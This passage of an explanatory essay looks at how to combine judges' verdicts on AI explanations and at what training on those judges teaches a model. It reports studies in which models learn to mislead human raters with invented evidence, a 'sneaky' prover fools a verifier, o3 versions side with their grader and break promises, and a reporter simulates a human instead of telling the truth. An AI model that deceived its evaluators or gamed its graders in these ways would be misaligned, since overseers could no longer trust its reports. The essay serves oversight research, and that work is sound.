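- **C:** "The lake contains a lot of bacteria that can make a poison. We don't know yet whether they have made any, so please stay out until the test is back."

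| Explanation | Experts who accept it | Residents who accept it | Total | Average of the two rates | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 5 | 64% | 29% |
| B | 0 of 3 (0%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 7 | 50% | 0% |
| C | 2 of 3 (67%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 6 | 62% | 57% |

If the explanation with the most votes wins, the town publishes B, which claims more than anyone knows. If only the experts vote, it publishes A, which most residents can't follow. Averaging the two groups' rates also selects A, but one more resident in favour of C would have changed the result. If the town compares the lower of the two groups' rates for each explanation and picks the highest, it publishes C.

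Weighting verdicts by reliability favors the experts' view. If experts are right 90% of the time and residents 60%, and each rejection counts against an explanation, the totals are 5.4 for A, 2.6 for C and −3.8 for B. The calculation treats the five residents' rejections of A as evidence that A is false, but they more likely rejected it because they didn't know what a microcystin assay was.

### Fact and comprehension need different rules

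Whether poison has turned up in the lake is a question of fact with one answer for everybody. The judges are all trying to measure the same thing, so it makes sense to combine their verdicts and give more weight to judges who have done well on test questions. Setting a minimum for the worst-served group would be inappropriate, because A doesn't become less accurate when residents reject it. A group's objection is still worth investigating, in case its members know something the experts don't.

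Understanding varies from reader to reader, so there is no single fact that a larger crowd could get closer to, and Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply. If 70% of residents understand the warning, the other 30% may still go swimming. A full breakdown of comprehension across the groups that have to act on the explanation is more useful, with a minimum set for the group that understands it least. Comprehension should be tested rather than self-reported, because the residents who accepted B presumably felt that they understood it perfectly.

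The town's question, "Is this explanation acceptable?", mixed the two. Suppose the town now asks about them separately. Experts say whether each explanation is true. Comparable groups of seven residents each read one explanation and then answer "Has anyone found poison in the lake?" The correct answer is "not yet".

| Explanation | Experts who call it true | Residents who answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
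| A | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 |
| B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 6 of 7 |

The expert who had rejected C thought it was true but wanted it to include the cell count. Some of the residents who had rejected C understood it but disliked being left in doubt. C does at least as well as the others on both questions, and B, which won the original vote, does worst on both.

The original votes could also have hidden a serious problem. If the expert who rejected C had recognised the bacteria as a harmless strain that can't make the poison, C would be false, but the first table would still show two experts and four residents in favour. A separate question about whether C was true, with room for a reason, would have revealed her objection, and the town could have checked the strain instead of letting the other two experts outvote her.

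Combining the questions can also reject an explanation that passes both. Suppose three judges must say whether an explanation is both accurate and clear:

| Judge | Accurate? | Clear? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most judges can find an explanation accurate, and most can find it clear, while a majority still votes that it is not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this kind of case under judgment aggregation. Whether a group does better by voting on the conclusion or on each premise depends, roughly, on which its members are competent to judge. Few people can judge both whether a statement about bacteria is true and whether residents will understand it, which favours asking the two questions separately.

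The town could then apply the two rules in order. It would look into the experts' disagreements, discard any explanation they find false, and choose from the rest the one with the best result in the group that understands it least. If the AI had offered only A and B, this procedure would have selected A, which five of the seven residents misunderstood. Majority voting would have selected B, and a floor of 50% in each group would have rejected both. The town would have needed someone to rewrite A, because an aggregation rule only selects from existing explanations.

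## What happens when an AI is trained to satisfy the chosen judges

The town had to choose among explanations its AI had already written. If the town also trained the AI on the residents' votes, those votes would affect what the AI wrote next. A judge's mistakes would then do more harm, because training makes an AI produce more of whatever the judge approves.

Suppose a judge approves 20% of false explanations. That may be good enough for estimating how accurate an AI is, since an overseer who knows the error rate can correct for it. But if the AI makes ten independent attempts at a false explanation, the chance that at least one of them passes is

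1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

During training an AI makes many thousands of attempts, and each approval makes similar explanations more likely.

The damage depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose two farmers judge the crop insurer's explanations, and each approves 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The first farmer's mistakes are random. The second approves anything that quotes an exact satellite reading, real or invented, and a fifth of the false explanations happen to contain one.

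The two farmers would get the same score on a test. Training on the first farmer's verdicts favours true explanations, because they pass 90% of the time and false ones pass 20%. Training on the second farmer's verdicts favours explanations that cite satellite readings. A false explanation with an invented reading always passes, so it does better than the average true one. The second farmer's approval rate would climb towards 100% whether or not the explanations became more accurate.

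### Upgrading the judge

The obvious remedy is a judge with fewer blind spots, and Christiano and colleagues consider a series of better judges for the SmartVault, the imaginary building whose AI might fool the camera watching a diamond. They want training to produce a direct translator, which reports what the AI knows, rather than a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude. For each judge, they look for a dishonest reporter that would still pass the training.

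The first judge is an *observer* who watches the footage and labels what happened. A reporter can satisfy this judge by predicting the observer's conclusions, but it will give wrong answers whenever the footage is misleading.

The second is an *operator*, who runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the observer, and then labels the result himself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one, while the observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer and loses reward, so the operator's labels are an improvement. But a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, would match those labels. It would still miss an attack based on something no person knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's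 memory.

The third judge is a *human taught by AI*. AI assistants do research and explain the results to the operator, who then learns about the transistors too. The authors generously assume that these assistants are honest. In their counterexample, ordinary training adjusts an AI until it predicts well, without anyone having to understand how it does so. Turning the same knowledge into something a person can follow might take far more computing power, just as it may be harder to build an AI that explains why a protein folds in a certain way than one that predicts the shape. With similar computing power, the vault's AI could know things that the assistants had not yet worked out. A reporter that simulates the taught human would pass training but miss attacks that use those things.

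The last judge is a *human with the best predictive model*. This person adopts whatever picture of the world predicts the footage best, rather than learning through research. A computer search finds that picture, using the same computing budget as the AI's training. But the best picture may not include anything called a diamond. It might describe only particles. The person could then predict every frame of the footage without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues think people might eventually recognise which parts of the new picture correspond to familiar objects, but they wanted a method that would work for any picture and did not have one.

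Replacing the nurse with the engineer as the judge of the fridge reports is the same kind of upgrade. It removes the errors the engineer can catch, but a reporter that simulates the engineer still passes.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse at every stage. As with the doctored camera, a wrong label penalises the direct translator but not a simulator that reproduces the mistake. Even one mistake therefore favours the simulator, unless something else outweighs it, such as the simulator being harder to learn.

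### Are these only worst cases?

These counterexamples show only possible failures, because Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible AI for which it fails, however improbable. They accept that training on easy questions might well produce an honest reporter, since the AI already understands what is happening and translating that understanding may be the simplest way to answer. They concentrate on worst cases because a method that works on today's systems could stop working soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another.

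An oversight method that usually works may still be worth having, and experiments can test whether existing methods do. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several ways of getting true answers out of a model without reliable human labels on the task. For one method, they trained a simple detector on easy number comparisons and applied it to harder questions. For others, they used no labels and looked for patterns in the model's activations, for instance by requiring a statement and its opposite to get opposite verdicts.

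The methods did worse when some other feature stood out more than truth. In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the researchers asked whether politicians' and commentators' statements were factually correct, and nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Combining methods only partly helped.

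A method that picks up what a character believes when it should pick up what is true makes roughly the same mistake as the human simulator. Canavan and colleagues' results show that the worry extends beyond contrived worst cases. But they used two Llama models from 2024, did not let them reason before answering, and did not try methods that retrain the whole model, so the results don't show how often newer methods would fail. Canavan and colleagues also point out that an overseer without an answer key may not notice a failure.

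### Training for human approval

An early experiment on training for approval seemed to confirm the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models, now several generations old, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Reward models that imitated human judgments scored the answers. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

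| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, model of judgments on similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, model of general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after training, but the models' arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and contained more believable invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read, so people relied on tests they wrote themselves, which wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the judge's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

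Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the set-up, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the reward models never saw the stories, and that the model answering the questions saw only the opening of each story, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could earn more reward only by sounding right. When the researchers reran the version with general preferences using a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, where the original had shown no improvement.

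Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human judging. They found that with the newer model, accuracy did not fall during training even when they cut the stories short again, so the original result seems fragile. They still accept that training on human feedback gives an AI an incentive to mislead.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it shows what can happen when the reward comes from a judge without access to the evidence. A farmer who reads an account of how the insurer's software reached its decision is in a similar position. But the insurer's AI, unlike the model in the experiment, may have the information it needs to give a true account.

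### Training for solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make it harder for a model to win approval with a false answer. Working at OpenAI, they used GPT-4-family models and primary-school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

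Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had three steps:

1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In its helpful role, it earns most for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns most for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
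3. Add the prover's new solutions, including the ones that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data, and start again from fresh copies of both models.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, and people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the untrained model and correct far more often. But they were correct less often than those of the model trained only on final answers, a gap in accuracy the paper calls a "legibility tax".

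When the verifier had about a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training was unstable. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped improving and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, although they can't rule out that different settings would have worked. A company that uses a copy of its own AI as the judge might run into the same problem.

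### From one judge to another

Both experiments used one judge in training and had people do the checking, so they show whether an AI's success with one judge carries over to another. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, success at fooling a reward model, or at passing two simple tests, carried over to people. In the maths experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, clarity for a small model carried over to people. Deception apparently did too, since people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, and not for being correct, people showed no clear improvement at checking its solutions, though this result also comes from a flawed pilot.

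None of these experiments trained an AI to satisfy one kind of judge, such as lay readers, and then tested it on another, such as experts. The effect on the second group would depend on how far the two groups share their mistakes. Suppose there are 100 kinds of false explanation, and lay judges approve 20 of them while experts approve 5, including 4 of the 20. If the AI learns to write only the kinds that lay judges approve, experts will approve 4 in 20 of its false explanations, so their error rate will rise from 5% to 20% even though the AI was never trained on experts' verdicts. If the experts' mistakes were unrelated to the lay judges', their error rate would stay at 5%.

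### Siding with the grader

An AI might also learn to work out what its current judge rewards and provide it, which is more general than learning one judge's weaknesses. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The judge was a grader, an automated program that scores a model's output.

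A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader and the developers favor the same behavior. To tell these models apart, the researchers made those preferences conflict. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by using it.

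| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, the model broke its promise 16 percentage points more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing than when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training, the gap was 78 points. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents mainly made it keep its word when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An overseer who tested only the honesty condition would have thought the model mostly trustworthy.

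Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern with trivial matters such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend towards the grader was strong in some coding tests and weak or uncertain in others. None of the tests involved judging explanations, and OpenAI did not release the versions of o3 that were tested.

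The finding matters for choosing judges because a model of this kind could exploit lay readers, experts or a mixed panel without separate training for each, as long as it could identify which of them was reading.

### How persuasive AI already is

Persuasion experiments suggest how much an AI could sway a judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the United Kingdom discuss policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for them and stood to win up to £1,000. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

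Much of the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Knowing more about the issue gave people limited protection, reducing the AI's lead over human persuaders from 7.0 points among those who knew less to 5.4 points among those who knew more.

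These are changes of opinion, which can be corrections. An earlier study bears more directly on accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting it to persuade made it up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate, even though nobody had asked for false claims. A model pushed to supply more facts probably runs out of well-supported ones.

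A limit on length might therefore protect judges as well as readers. It would also encourage the AI to drop the qualifiers that make a claim true, so somebody would still have to check what the AI left out.

### The likely failure of each kind of judge

If training exploits whatever a judge gets wrong, the weaknesses of each kind of judge suggest what an AI would learn from it.

Lay judges find circular explanations more satisfying when they contain technical terms, so training an AI on their ratings would reward it for using jargon when it has no explanation to give.

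Experts can fill in a missing step from memory, but every step the AI writes down gives them another chance to find a mistake. An AI trained on their verdicts could therefore gain by leaving steps out.

*Rules that require every group's approval* penalize specific claims. Suppose each of five groups independently has a 10% chance of objecting to any specific claim. An explanation with one such claim is approved by all five 59% of the time (0.9^5), and one with three is approved 21% of the time (0.9^15). "Conditions at the lake are not currently ideal for swimming" would nearly always pass because it contains nothing to object to, but it doesn't mention the bacteria.

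Each *personalised explanation* is judged by a single reader. If she tends to approve of what she already believes, an AI that knows her opinions can win her approval by agreeing with them.

The evidence for these predictions varies:

| Judge or rule | Likely result of training | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lay judges | Jargon in place of an explanation | Inferred from readers' ratings, without any training |
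| Judges who can't see the evidence | Invented or selective evidence | Observed by Wen and colleagues, in a flawed set-up |
| Experts | Missing steps | Inferred |
| A small AI model | Errors that are hard to spot | Observed by Kirchner and colleagues, when they rewarded the prover for deceiving |
| Approval from every group | Vague wording | Inferred |
| A single reader | Flattery and agreement | Observed for one-digit sums, with a reward designed to favour agreement; inferred for explanations |

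In Chan and colleagues' study of personalised medical summaries, the summaries became less accurate when the models knew more about the reader. This is not clear evidence for the last row, because the researchers gave the models profiles in a prompt and did not train them on readers' approval. They also tested for prejudice about groups such as ethnic minorities, not for flattery, and found no such prejudice in GPT-5.2's summaries.

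### Hidden and rotating judges

One remedy is to pick the judge for each explanation at random from a varied pool, without telling the AI who it will be. If a made-up satellite reading would fool two farmers in a pool of ten, a false explanation that relies on it passes 20% of the time, much less often than a true one. One person's fixed blind spot then affects training in the same way random mistakes would.

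Rotating judges works only for mistakes they don't all share. If all ten farmers take an exact figure as proof, rotation changes nothing. The AI must also be unable to guess who is judging, or it can give invented readings only to the two farmers who believe them. The closest evidence comes from Kirchner and colleagues, whose verifier changed every round and became harder to fool. But each new verifier had learned from its predecessors' mistakes, and rotation alone doesn't teach judges about earlier mistakes.

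An overseer can also keep some judges out of training and use them only to measure the result. If the training judges' approval rises from 75% to 95% while the hidden judges' approval stays at 75%, the AI has probably learned to please the first group. The hidden judges become less reliable as a check if developers consult them too often. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of an AI, each with a true approval rate of 75%, has the hidden judges rate 100 explanations from each, and releases the version they like best. That version will typically score about 83%, with the extra 8 points due to luck.

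### Rewarding comprehension

Developers could also reward an AI for what readers can do after reading its explanation rather than for their approval, as in Stuart Armstrong's exam with unpredictable questions. That would remove the incentive to make people merely feel that they understand.

But the questions need a reliable answer key. If the insurer's experts wrongly believe that the barley was dead before the storm, training would reward an AI most for the explanations that most clearly teach farmers the same mistake.

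### Rewarding accuracy separately

The most direct remedy is to base the reward for accuracy on something other than the reader's verdict. Wen and colleagues tried this by rewarding their models only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the models misled people far less than when the reward imitated human judgment. But the training didn't reward good explanations, so the explanations for the story questions were often unconvincing, and people tended to answer that they were unsure.

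Developers therefore need to reward both accuracy and clarity, and how they combine the two matters. Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding the helpful prover for convincing the verifier only if its answer was correct. Training worked less well than under their main rule, which also penalised every solution the verifier found less convincing than average, correct or not. They suggest it might be better still to let one model solve the problem freely and train a second to write up the solution for people. That could avoid the legibility tax, but when the write-up is meant to explain the AI's own reasoning, it adds the risk that the second model will write a clear argument the first never used.

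A separate check also has to cover cases where the AI doesn't expect to be checked. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and a model like that might explain itself accurately only when it thinks someone is checking. Unannounced checks on ordinary cases would be more likely to catch this, provided the AI can't recognise them.

Developers already have answer keys for maths problems and tests for programs. To check an AI's account of its own reasons, they would have to run experiments, such as removing the satellite image, and reward the AI if it had correctly said whether the image mattered. Each experiment checks only the reason someone thought to test. If the insurer always tests the image, the AI may become accurate about images while still being rewarded for sounding right to readers about the farmer's payment history or the size of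 his farm.
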